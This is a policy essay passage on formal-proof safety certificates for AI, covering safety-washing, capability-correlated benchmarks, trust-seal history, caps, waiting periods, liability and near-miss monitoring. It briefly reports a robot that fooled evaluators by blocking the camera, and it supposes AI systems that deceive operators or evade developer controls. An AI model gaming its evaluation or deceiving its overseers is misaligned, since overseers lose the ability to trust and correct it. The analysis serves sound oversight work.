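Honest work can mislead people too, because an AI system may look safer than it is. One robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned instead to put its hand between the object and the camera, and the people judging it thought it had succeeded. Guest and colleagues worried that success with current systems, such as fixing the Bing chatbot, could also mislead. They add in a footnote that a developer may remove some dangers while nobody notices the others. For example, a language model that no longer helps terrorists use viruses might still help them with other pathogens.

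A proof would not rule out the robot's trick if the specification only required the camera image to show the hand at the object. The footnote's example is closest to what could go wrong under a mandate. A proof about viruses could be flawless, but people could cause harm by mistaking it for a proof about bioterrorism.

### Safety scores that measured capability

Before proofs became practical, developers mostly supported their safety claims with scores on standard tests, called benchmarks. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether safety benchmarks measure how capable a model is rather than how safe it is. If they do, a company can raise its safety scores by training a bigger model, then announce a safety advance without having done any safety work.

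They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, a weighted sum of its results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They chose the weights to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, which was about 71%. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

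| What the safety benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral judgements | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Treating groups of people equally | 33% |
| Resisting tricks that people have written to get harmful answers | −31% |
| Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge that would help make biological weapons | −88% |

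The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the benchmarks in the top three rows look much like further tests of capability. More capable models tended to do worse on the benchmarks in the bottom three rows.

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks closely track capability, but that share depends on which benchmarks they counted. One was a set of graduate-level science questions. Researchers had used it to study how people could supervise an AI that knows more than they do, but few people would otherwise call it a safety test. An improvement on a benchmark that closely tracks capability can still be real, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods may well be safer, but the high correlation suggests that the developer would have got the improvement anyway.

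Those models are long out of date, but later work has found similar problems. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One benchmark tests how well a model can pick out the unsafe ones from records of what agents did. The results correlated strongly with general knowledge on one metric (0.71, where 1 is perfect) but hardly at all on another (0.16). A developer could therefore make the same test look like a measure of safety or of capability by choosing the metric.

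The benchmark's main score had a worse flaw. It is the harmonic mean of two numbers: the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right, and the share of unsafe records that the model catches. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" is therefore right 52.7% of the time and catches everything, so it scores

2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69.

Giving the same answer every time scored better than five of the 21 models with valid results, though all five could tell safe from unsafe to some extent. A constant answer is the benchmark's equivalent of an empty specification, which every program satisfies.

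Most benchmarks also have a narrow scope. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 81% tested only for risks their designers had defined in advance. Only about a third came with a statement of what they left out.

### What can mislead when the proof is correct

A developer can raise a benchmark score by training on similar questions or choosing a more favorable metric, but it can't game a proof this way because, as *Provably safe systems* argues, even the most powerful AI cannot prove a false theorem. A misleading proof claim will therefore usually go wrong in the choice of theorem, in unstated assumptions, or in the step from "this component is verified" to "this AI is safe".

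A study of automated financial advisers shows how easily this happens. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, give an example of a theorem that someone might prove about such an adviser. Its main part is roughly this:

*For every customer x: if x is averse to risk, the portfolio recommended to x is low-risk.*

Tausch and colleagues add that an adviser with this proof "can be employed in real world safely". But the theorem depends on what counts as low-risk, and in 2006 a portfolio of AAA mortgage securities would have qualified. An adviser that charges ruinous fees could also satisfy the theorem. The researchers had nothing to sell, so this looks like an honest mistake, but a marketing department would have more reason to make the same claim.

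The step from a component to the whole AI may be the easiest to exploit, because a company can mislead people without saying anything false. Programmers have proved properties of an entire operating-system kernel, seL4, the core program that controls what other programs may do on a computer. A company could run its chatbot on seL4 and advertise an AI "built on formally verified foundations". The kernel's proof would help keep intruders out, but it would have no bearing on the chatbot's advice.

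Proponents of proofs can fairly reply that a published, machine-checkable theorem is easier to scrutinise than an evaluation report. Anyone with the theorem and its proof can rerun the check themselves, while a reader of the report has to trust the evaluator's choice of questions, the grading and often the claim that the company is selling the model it tested.

A theorem about every input also avoids a problem with test results. Yu and colleagues found that similar scores can conceal different risks. An older model, Claude 3 Haiku, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. Hateful requests are nearly three times as common in real use, so the model would answer about six times as many. If a developer proved that the model refused every such request, nobody would need to know how common they were.

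This reply is convincing about whether a claim is true, but weaker about whether the claim matters, because the reader still has to understand the theorem. Unlike the Riemann hypothesis, "low-risk" and "harmful" have no agreed formal statement, so a company would write its own definitions, possibly thousands of lines long. A buyer may then learn more from a mediocre test of the whole system than from a perfect proof about a minor part of it. The reply also assumes that the company publishes the theorem. If it issues a certificate but keeps the theorem secret, outsiders have less to examine than they would with an ordinary evaluation report.

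### What happened with website trust seals

Website trust seals show what can happen when people rely on a mark without reading the rules behind it. In the 2000s many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without the seal, using data from a company called SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software visited sites automatically, entered a different email address in each form to see how much junk mail followed, and installed downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware.

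Among roughly half a million popular sites, those with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without it. Fifty of the 924 certified sites (5.4%) failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 2.5% of uncertified sites.

A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of the others, so a well-informed visitor should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which a seal that is easy to get appeals most to sites that have trouble earning trust in other ways. The difference remained when he allowed for a site's popularity, and it was smaller but still present among sites with downloads or sign-up forms.

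TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that about 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had needed to change something first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's comparison if the applicants were worse than other sites to begin with. Edelman was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which is a reason for some caution, but the software applied the same tests to sites with and without the seal.

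The study is most relevant to proofs because the rules behind TRUSTe's seal covered privacy policies and complaints but did not restrict spyware or the amount of email a site could send. One certified site's form led to 485 emails a week. Many of the failures therefore broke no rules, and visitors could have been misled even if TRUSTe had enforced its rules perfectly.

The FTC (2015), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe had skipped promised annual rechecks more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). The FTC had endorsed private seals in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive privacy regulation, so the government was relying on certificates instead of rules.

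A stricter rival, BBBOnLine, did better. It required a satisfactory record of handling complaints and examined applicants in more detail. Only three of its 287 sites (1%) failed, though that is too few to be sure its sites were safer than average. Its checks were slow, few sites joined, and it eventually closed the programme to new applicants.

Bad websites were over-represented among those with certificates. This could not happen with developers under a mandate, because every developer would need a certificate. But if developers could choose what to prove, those with the most to hide would have the most reason to choose an easy theorem.

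### Whether people respond to labels

Safety-washing works only if people respond to the label, and recent experiments suggest ordinary users respond less than one might expect. In an online study, Tausch and colleagues asked 520 people to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest any part of it. Each participant got either an AI adviser with no quality mark, an AI adviser certified by TÜV (a well-known German inspection body), an AI adviser with a mathematical proof of its "correct functioning", or a certified human adviser.

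The proof did not raise trust. People with the verified AI rated their trust at 3.04 out of 5, compared with 3.16 for people whose AI had no mark. They invested about €56,000 on average, compared with about €51,700, but this difference was not statistically significant. The true effect could be anything from about €3,000 less to €12,000 more. The median investment was €65,000 with the verified AI and €50,000 with the unmarked one, which may hint at a real effect, but the money was imaginary and the study needs repeating with real stakes.

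The proof did make people feel they understood the adviser better (a rating of 3.30, compared with 2.95). That is a little worrying, because the introduction they read promised correct results without explaining what "correct" meant. People also gave much more weight to outcomes than to quality marks. Those told that their investment had done well rated the adviser far more dependable than those told that it had lost money, although both groups were also told that the market was partly responsible. With AI, a run of good results might therefore increase people's reliance more than any certificate would.

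*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with an AI that tended to agree with them. A label disclosing this tendency slightly lowered their trust in the AI but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them. A list of exclusions on a certificate might similarly make people think less of a system without making them rely on it less.

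Trust in a label may also depend on who backs it. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), people mostly based their trust on the responsible authority and on their own experience. A legal mandate would put a government's authority behind every proof, and no experiment has tried to reproduce that condition. The experiments also tested members of the public, but officials, executives and purchasing managers would do the most to raise exposure under a mandate. They may understand proofs better than the public does, but they may also have more reason to accept a convenient one.

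### How to read an announcement

A reader without mathematical training can judge most proof claims in five steps.

1. Find the theorem. This means the formal statement that the checker accepted, rather than a description of it. If the developer won't show it to anyone, the proof shouldn't influence a decision.
2. Restate it in plain words, without using "safe", "secure" or "correct". Then imagine the worst system that would still satisfy it.
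3. List its assumptions about the equipment, the data and the people involved.
4. Name the harms it omits. It helps to write down the harms that matter before looking at the theorem, since the theorem's wording tends to narrow one's imagination.
5. See who chose it, and when. A developer that chooses the theorem after building the system can simply choose something it is able to prove.

The three announcements below are invented, and all of them concern the hospital group from earlier examples.

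*"We have proved that our login program admits nobody without a valid credential. The proof does not cover stolen passwords or what people do once they are logged in. The theorem, the proof and our assumptions are on our website."*

This is an honest, narrow claim. The theorem is public, and the plain version is almost the same as the announcement. But the worst program that satisfies the theorem never lets anybody in, so it would pass the check and lock every nurse out during an emergency. The hospital should ask for a second proof that everyone with a valid credential gets in, or at least test that they do. Apart from that, it can rely on the claim. It matters little that the developer chose the theorem, because the hospital's own security staff would probably have chosen the same one.

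*"Our drug-ordering agent cannot order an unsafe dose. A mathematical proof guarantees it."*

The theorem, which is in a technical appendix, is that the agent never orders more of a drug than a national table allows for the patient's recorded weight. An agent could satisfy this while ordering the wrong drug, or far too little of the right one. The proof also assumes that the recorded weight is accurate. If a nurse entered a 20 kg child's weight in pounds, the record would show 44 kg, and the agent could order 2.2 times the proper maximum with a valid certificate. It is reassuring that the developer did not write the table. The proof is useful, but "unsafe dose" is too broad a description of what it rules out, and "more than the listed maximum for the recorded weight" would be accurate.

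*"Meet the world's first provably safe AI. Every answer passes through a mathematically verified safety system."*

The announcement includes no theorem. Suppose the hospital insists on seeing it and receives this:

*For every input x, the program sends an answer to the user only if filter F has approved that answer.*

The theorem establishes that the program never skips the filter. The filter is a neural network that looks for dangerous answers, and nobody has proved anything about how well it works. The worst system that satisfies the theorem has a filter that approves everything. If the real filter misses one dangerous answer in 20, the hospital's patients will receive those answers, and the certificate will be valid each time. The developer chose the theorem after building the filter, probably because this was the part it could prove.

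The company's proof is still useful, because attackers often look for ways around a filter. An honest version of the claim would be that no answer reaches a user without the filter's approval, but that the filter missed 5% of dangerous answers in tests. The hospital would then know to ask about the tests.

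## Set rules that limit the extra risk-taking, and measure it

A hospital can avoid false assurance by reading a certificate carefully, but that won't stop a developer that understands the certificate and takes more risk anyway. A mandate would need further rules to limit this risk-taking, preferably written before companies come to depend on the certificates.

Some of these rules would resemble ones that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants governments to apply to the leading AI companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a "speed limit" on using AI to build better AI, and limits that stop capability from advancing faster than safety. Most of these proposals would suit proof-checking hardware, though they don't mention it.

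### Limits that a certificate does not loosen

Trammell suggests pairing a gain in safety with a cap on capability. In his model, the developer with *k* = 1 started with a capability *C* of 1 and a 61% chance of survival. A cap changes what happens when safety doubles:

| When safety doubles, the limit on *C* | *C* | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| does not exist | 3 | 47% |
| doubles too | 2 | 61% |
| rises by half | 1.5 | 69% |
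| stays where it was | 1 | 78% |

A limit that rises in step with safety prevents a backfire, but the developer still uses the whole safety gain to increase capability. The offset is therefore 1 and risk stays at its original level, which is acceptable only if that level was acceptable to begin with.

Recent industry proposals are closest to this kind of limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Developers could pass each successive threshold by showing that they had sufficient safeguards. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, is right that this sets no final ceiling, but calling it a fancy way of saying there are no limits is too harsh, because a limit that holds until developers show sufficient safeguards is much better than none.

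According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, Amodei had considered capping the computing power that companies use for capabilities research, but now prefers to block models that reach a capability threshold without matching safety and security. Amodei argues that this rewards companies for making models safer, while a cap on computing only slows them down. That argument is weaker under a hardware mandate, because developers would need a proof to run their systems at all, which would give them a reason to work on safety even under a fixed cap.

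A fixed cap works against risk compensation, moral hazard and false assurance alike, since it limits exposure whatever the developer's motive. It also gives up the most benefit of any rule. A hospital group limited to 10 wards couldn't extend its drug-ordering agent to an eleventh, even though expected harm would stay below its old level until the agent reached 48 wards. Guest and colleagues warn that restricting access to large computing clusters could also concentrate power in a few hands. Caps on computing power have a further problem, which is that computing power is a rough measure of danger, since developers keep finding ways to do more with the same amount.

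A regulator could reduce these drawbacks by raising the cap now and then, in a separate decision based on the safety record. Aviation regulators did this when they let twin-engine aircraft fly further from an airport. The cap should not rise automatically when a certificate is issued.

Trammell also advises improving the safety of systems that would have run anyway, and avoiding work that mainly makes shelved systems releasable. A mandate could follow this advice by first offering certificates for kinds of AI already in wide use. The most capable new systems would remain under the old restrictions, whatever their developers could prove.

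### Waiting periods

A regulator could copy a limit that Anthropic already places on itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety and security staff can use it. Parekh reports that Amodei wants a law to require 60 to 90 days.

A similar wait between a certificate and any expansion would give evaluators time to look for harms that the specification omits. It would also delay risk compensation. Suppose the hospital group's certificate cuts expected harm by 79%, and the group intends to expand until expected harm returns to its old level. A 90-day wait would prevent the equivalent of about 71 days of harm at the old rate. It would do this only once, so a waiting period can't replace a cap.

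A company that waits loses more ground when its rivals don't have to wait. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are seldom more than a few months apart, and seldom more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A 90-day delay could therefore use up between a quarter and half of the American lead. The real loss would probably be smaller, because the proposed wait stops only one use of the model, but the risk of falling behind explains why Amodei wants a law that binds every leading company. He rejects a general pause, though, as infeasible and undesirable.

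### A statement of residual risk

A certificate should come with an estimate of what it leaves uncovered, in words that a hospital manager can use. For the drug-ordering agent, it might read:

*The proof rules out doses above the listed maximum for the patient's recorded weight. It does not cover wrong drugs, harmful combinations or mistakes in the record. We estimate that 21% to 41% of the expected harm remains. Using the agent on 2.5 to 4.8 times as many wards could cancel the gain. We do not know whether these figures would hold for a more capable model.*

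The range reflects whether the proof covers 80% or 60% of the harm. The last sentence follows a recommendation from Guest and colleagues that developers make clear when a safety technique works on current systems but may fail on stronger ones.

This rule targets false assurance and requires little work beyond making the estimate. Experiments with cruise control and with warning labels on AI suggest that it may not achieve much by itself. A statement also gives a well-informed developer no reason to take fewer risks. The rule would probably work better if managers had to use the estimate, for example by calculating the expected total harm before they extended the agent to new wards.

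Trammell's model suggests going further and letting people think a protection is weaker than it is, since they would then expand less. But they might then not adopt it. Suppose harm without the protection is 1 unit a year, and the protection cuts it to 0.208. If understating the protection stops a hospital from doubling its use of the agent, it prevents 0.208 units of harm a year. If it delays adoption by a year, it allows another 0.792 units of harm, and the hospital would have to go almost four years without doubling its use to make up for that.

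This matters less for companies under a mandate, because they would have to comply, but legislators could still delay a mandate that sounded weak. People who discovered a deliberate understatement would also distrust later statements. A regulator should publish its best estimate and the range around it, without adjusting either to influence behaviour.

### Certificates that expire

An expiry date limits how long people can keep relying on a certificate after its assumptions stop being true. Suppose again that a world model has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong each hour. If the regulator wanted a guarantee of at least 99%, the certificate could last about 100 hours. At 90%, it could last about 44 days.

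Before a certificate is renewed, somebody has to check whether its assumptions still hold, for example whether a pharmacist still reviews unusual orders and whether anyone has found a way to forge the chip's signatures. Running the checker again isn't enough, because the same proof would pass again. A new model version, or a decision to remove a human safeguard, should end the certificate early.

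These checks take skilled people, so doing them every few weeks in every hospital would be impractical unless monitoring could handle most of the work. Renewal can also become a formality, as it apparently did at TRUSTe. The more companies depend on a certificate, the harder it is to refuse renewal. Staggered expiry dates would at least prevent thousands of systems from losing their certificates on the same day, and each system would need a safe mode to fall back on.

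### Other safeguards stay in force

The law should state that a certificate does not replace licences, evaluations or human review. This guards against false assurance, and it stops hospitals from dropping a safeguard that the proof assumes, such as the pharmacist's review, once they have the certificate. If the proof makes a safeguard redundant, though, the hospital pays twice for the same protection. It should be able to apply to drop the safeguard by showing that the proof holds without it.

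Amodei's proposals would keep a lot of scrutiny. As Parekh describes them, companies would assess the risks whenever they started to train a frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies, or outsiders they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block training runs as well as releases. Evaluators with the same access as employees would check that safety practices worked as described.

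The evaluators' role is modeled on that of bank examiners. The precedent is useful but worrying, because examiners worked inside the largest American banks before the 2008 financial crisis and did not prevent it. Access helps only if somebody acts on what the evaluators find, so the power to block training is the more important proposal.

Anthropic's earlier draft bill was narrower. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), it would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. A regulator that had to prove imminent danger could do little about a developer gradually expanding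 because it had a certificate.

Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. A hardware mandate with the same provision would be less likely to displace stricter state rules.

### Liability that survives the certificate

To reduce moral hazard, the developer should bear more of the loss. Amodei argues that complying with regulation should not shield companies from liability, and neither should holding a valid certificate. If two permitted drugs in combination harm a hospital's patients, the developer shouldn't be able to defend itself with a proof about single doses. It seems fair to count the certificate as evidence of care only for the harms it covers.

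Liability alone can't close the dangerous valley. In the earlier example, the developer gained 10 from a release and lost 100 in a catastrophe, so its limit was 10%. To lower that limit to society's 0.5%, liability would have to raise the loss to 2,000. If the whole company is worth 500, it can't lose more than that, so its limit falls only to 2%.

Guest and colleagues mention a "windfall clause", under which developers would redistribute profits above some very high threshold. If the clause took half of the developer's gain, the limit for the company worth 500 would fall from 2% to 1%, which would make the valley much narrower but not eliminate it.

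Developers will object that it is unfair to punish a company that did everything the law required, and that heavy liability could keep useful systems off the market. The second objection is somewhat persuasive for moderately dangerous systems, which a mandate would otherwise help most, but much less so for systems whose expected harm exceeds their benefits.

### Independent review of specifications

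A proof checker can't distinguish a demanding specification from an empty one, so people outside the company have to read the specification, which makes safety-washing harder.

Guest and colleagues suggest that government agencies commission outside experts to assess claims about safety research and publish the results. The experts should be willing to praise good work even by companies they otherwise criticise, so that companies have a reason to do it. There may be too few experts to review thousands of specifications, and some specifications could reveal trade secrets. A public library of approved specifications for common tasks would reduce the work, but a mistake in one would affect everyone who used it.

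Payment is another difficulty. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's draft bill would let companies pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. That rules out paying for a favorable result, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the company, as the credit rating agencies did. It would be better for the regulator to assign the evaluators and charge companies a standard fee.

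Company proposals deserve the same scrutiny. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the AI industry should regulate itself and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow. That is a good reason to have someone other than the companies write the specifications and decide when they are strict enough, though it doesn't make the proposals bad.

### Staged, reversible deployment

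The last design choice is to increase exposure only as evidence accumulates. The hospital group might run its agent on 10 wards, review the results, and only then extend it to 20. This slows risk compensation and gives people a chance to discover if they have misunderstood the certificate.

Each stage has to be long enough for an absence of incidents to be informative. Suppose each ward used to average one serious incident every five years. Ten wards would then average half an incident in three months, so there is about a 61% chance of seeing none even if the certificate hasn't reduced the risk. The group would need to watch the 10 wards for about 18 months to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one incident at the old rate. During that time, patients on other wards would go without whatever benefits the agent brings.

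Each stage also has to be reversible. Guest and colleagues recommend that developers keep the ability to change or withdraw a deployment, for instance by letting customers use a model over the internet instead of giving them a copy. The hospital also has to keep enough trained staff to order drugs without the agent. Steps that can't be undone, such as publishing a model for anyone to download or making a dangerous virus, should not count as stages. Like a kill switch, the ability to turn back may make managers more willing to go ahead, so reversibility works best together with a cap.

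### What to record before the mandate

A regulator can't tell whether these rules work without knowing what people would have done otherwise. A baseline taken on the day a mandate comes into force might already include some of the response, because people can react early, as builders did when they moved in behind planned levees. The regulator should therefore start recording people's behavior before legislators settle on a mandate.

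The regulator should record how many AI systems are in use, how capable they are and what people allow them to do. It should also collect developers' plans for the next few years, in confidence, because an expansion that was already planned is not risk compensation. A company that knows how the regulator will use its plans has a reason to exaggerate them, so the regulator should compare them with chip orders and what the company tells investors.

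Recent pauses by AI developers are unusually concrete examples of restraint. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next models by at least six weeks to protect them better against theft and improve their alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, which Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes as a way to let safety measures keep up. According to Parekh, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September.

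Outsiders can count delays like these in days. If a 14-day wait shrank to two days after proof-checking hardware arrived, that would be a sign of compensation. It wouldn't be conclusive, because Anthropic calls its steps experiments and might end them for other reasons. The release pause is also due to end once Anthropic is satisfied with its tools for detecting misuse, so better safeguards are already supposed to lead to more releases.

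### What to compare

The regulator also needs a comparison group of similar places or companies that the mandate does not cover. Protected chips would take years to replace the others, so the regulator could compare hospitals that get them early with hospitals that get them late. But if the hospitals most eager to expand are first in the queue, the comparison will exaggerate risk compensation. Assigning places in the queue at random would solve this, as random assignment did for the Munich taxis.

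A comparison group can also be contaminated. If developers move their riskiest systems to countries without a mandate, those countries will look worse and the mandate will look better than it is.

The regulator should count incidents both per unit of exposure and in total, because the two can move in opposite directions, as they did for mining deaths after the safety lamp was introduced. It should also expect a mandate to improve reporting, which can make a safer system look more dangerous.

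Harms that the proof can't reduce would be particularly informative to count, as pedestrian deaths were in the seat-belt studies. If wrong-drug errors per ward rise after hospitals install an agent whose proof covers only doses, staff may be checking less or using the agent on harder cases.

Surveys can help separate false assurance from risk compensation and moral hazard. The regulator could give hospital managers a list of 10 possible harms and ask which ones the certificate rules out. It could then tell them the right answers and ask whether they would still extend the agent's use, and who would pay for a mistake. Survey answers are weaker evidence than behavior, so it would be useful to check what a sample of the managers actually did a year later.

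The first year's figures may look excellent because developers haven't had time to respond. The regulator will need to wait until protected chips have displaced the others, since any earlier judgement would cover only part of the response.

### A worked example

Suppose the hospitals in one region use drug-ordering agents on 100 wards, with 10 incidents per ward each year. Some years after a mandate, incidents per ward have fallen by 60% and the hospitals use the agents on 300 wards. In comparable regions without a mandate, use has doubled and incidents per ward have not changed.

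| | Wards | Incidents per ward | Total incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mandate | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| After the mandate | 300 | 4 | 1,200 |
| Expected without a mandate | 200 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Expected with the mandate but no extra growth | 200 | 4 | 800 |

Harm would have doubled to 2,000 incidents without the mandate, so the mandate cut harm by 40%, to 1,200 incidents. A critic could correctly point out that total harm still rose by 20%, and a supporter that the agents became 60% safer, but neither figure measures the mandate's effect.

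If the mandate had caused no extra growth, it would have prevented 1,200 incidents. It actually prevented 800. The offset is therefore

(1,200 − 800) / 1,200 = 1/3.

The offset formula gives the same answer with *r* = 0.4 and *g* = 300/200 = 1.5.

The result depends heavily on the comparison group. If the other regions had grown to 150 wards, the mandate would have cut harm by 20% and the offset would be about 0.67. If they had grown to 250, the mandate would have cut harm by 52% and the offset would be about 0.13. A regulator should publish this range along with the central estimate.

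The offset of one-third also covers only the growth in wards. If staff on each ward became more careless, the 60% fall already reflects that. Suppose engineers had good grounds to expect a fall of 80%, to two incidents per ward. With 200 wards, there would have been 400 incidents, and the mandate would have prevented 1,600. It prevented only 800, so the full offset would be one-half. Some of the shortfall could still come from an overly optimistic engineering estimate, so it is worth tracking the harms outside the proof separately.

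### Catastrophes too rare to count

This method needs many incidents, and catastrophes are too rare. Suppose a mandate leads governments to allow systems that triple the yearly risk of a catastrophe, from 1 in 500 to 3 in 500. The chance of 20 years without one falls only from 96% to 89%, so a regulator would learn almost nothing from such a period about which risk it faced. The regulator would need nearly 1,500 years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the yearly risk was below 1 in 500, assuming the risk stayed constant.

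A comparison group doesn't help much either. A virus released in a country without a mandate would also kill people in countries with one, and a single event, if it happened, wouldn't be enough for a comparison. The regulator also can't extrapolate from the 1,200 ordinary incidents, because the proof may work very well against wrong doses but do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

Earlier signs would have to stand in:

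| What to watch | What would suggest compensation | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time between training a model and using it widely | The wait gets shorter once certificates are available | Testing may have become faster |
| Near misses, where one safeguard fails and another prevents the harm | They become more frequent overall | People may be reporting more of them |
| Other safeguards | Companies drop human reviewers, evaluations or monitoring | Some may really be redundant |
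| Specifications | New ones have more exceptions or looser limits | The first ones may have been needlessly strict |
| Attacks by hired testers | The same effort finds more dangerous failures outside the proof | The testers may have improved |
| Beliefs of the people who approve deployments | They credit the certificate with preventing harms it doesn't cover | Beliefs may not affect their decisions |

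Near misses are probably the most useful measure because they can show that risk has changed even if nobody knows exactly how large it is. Suppose there are 10 near misses a year and one in 5,000 turns into a catastrophe, so the yearly risk is 1 in 500. If near misses double to 20, the risk doubles to 1 in 250. Nobody would know the one-in-5,000 figure, but a regulator could see near misses double within a few years.

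Counting near misses works only if they remain about as likely as before to become catastrophes. A more capable AI system might turn a larger share of them into catastrophes, and one that deceived its operators might cause a catastrophe without any near misses beforehand. A fall in near misses is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a rise is of danger.

The regulator should decide before the mandate begins which warning signs would stop further expansion. It might, for example, freeze the cap on capability if near misses rose for two years running, or if most of the managers it surveyed misunderstood their certificates. Once thousands of companies depend on the hardware, people will be paid to find an innocent explanation for each warning sign.
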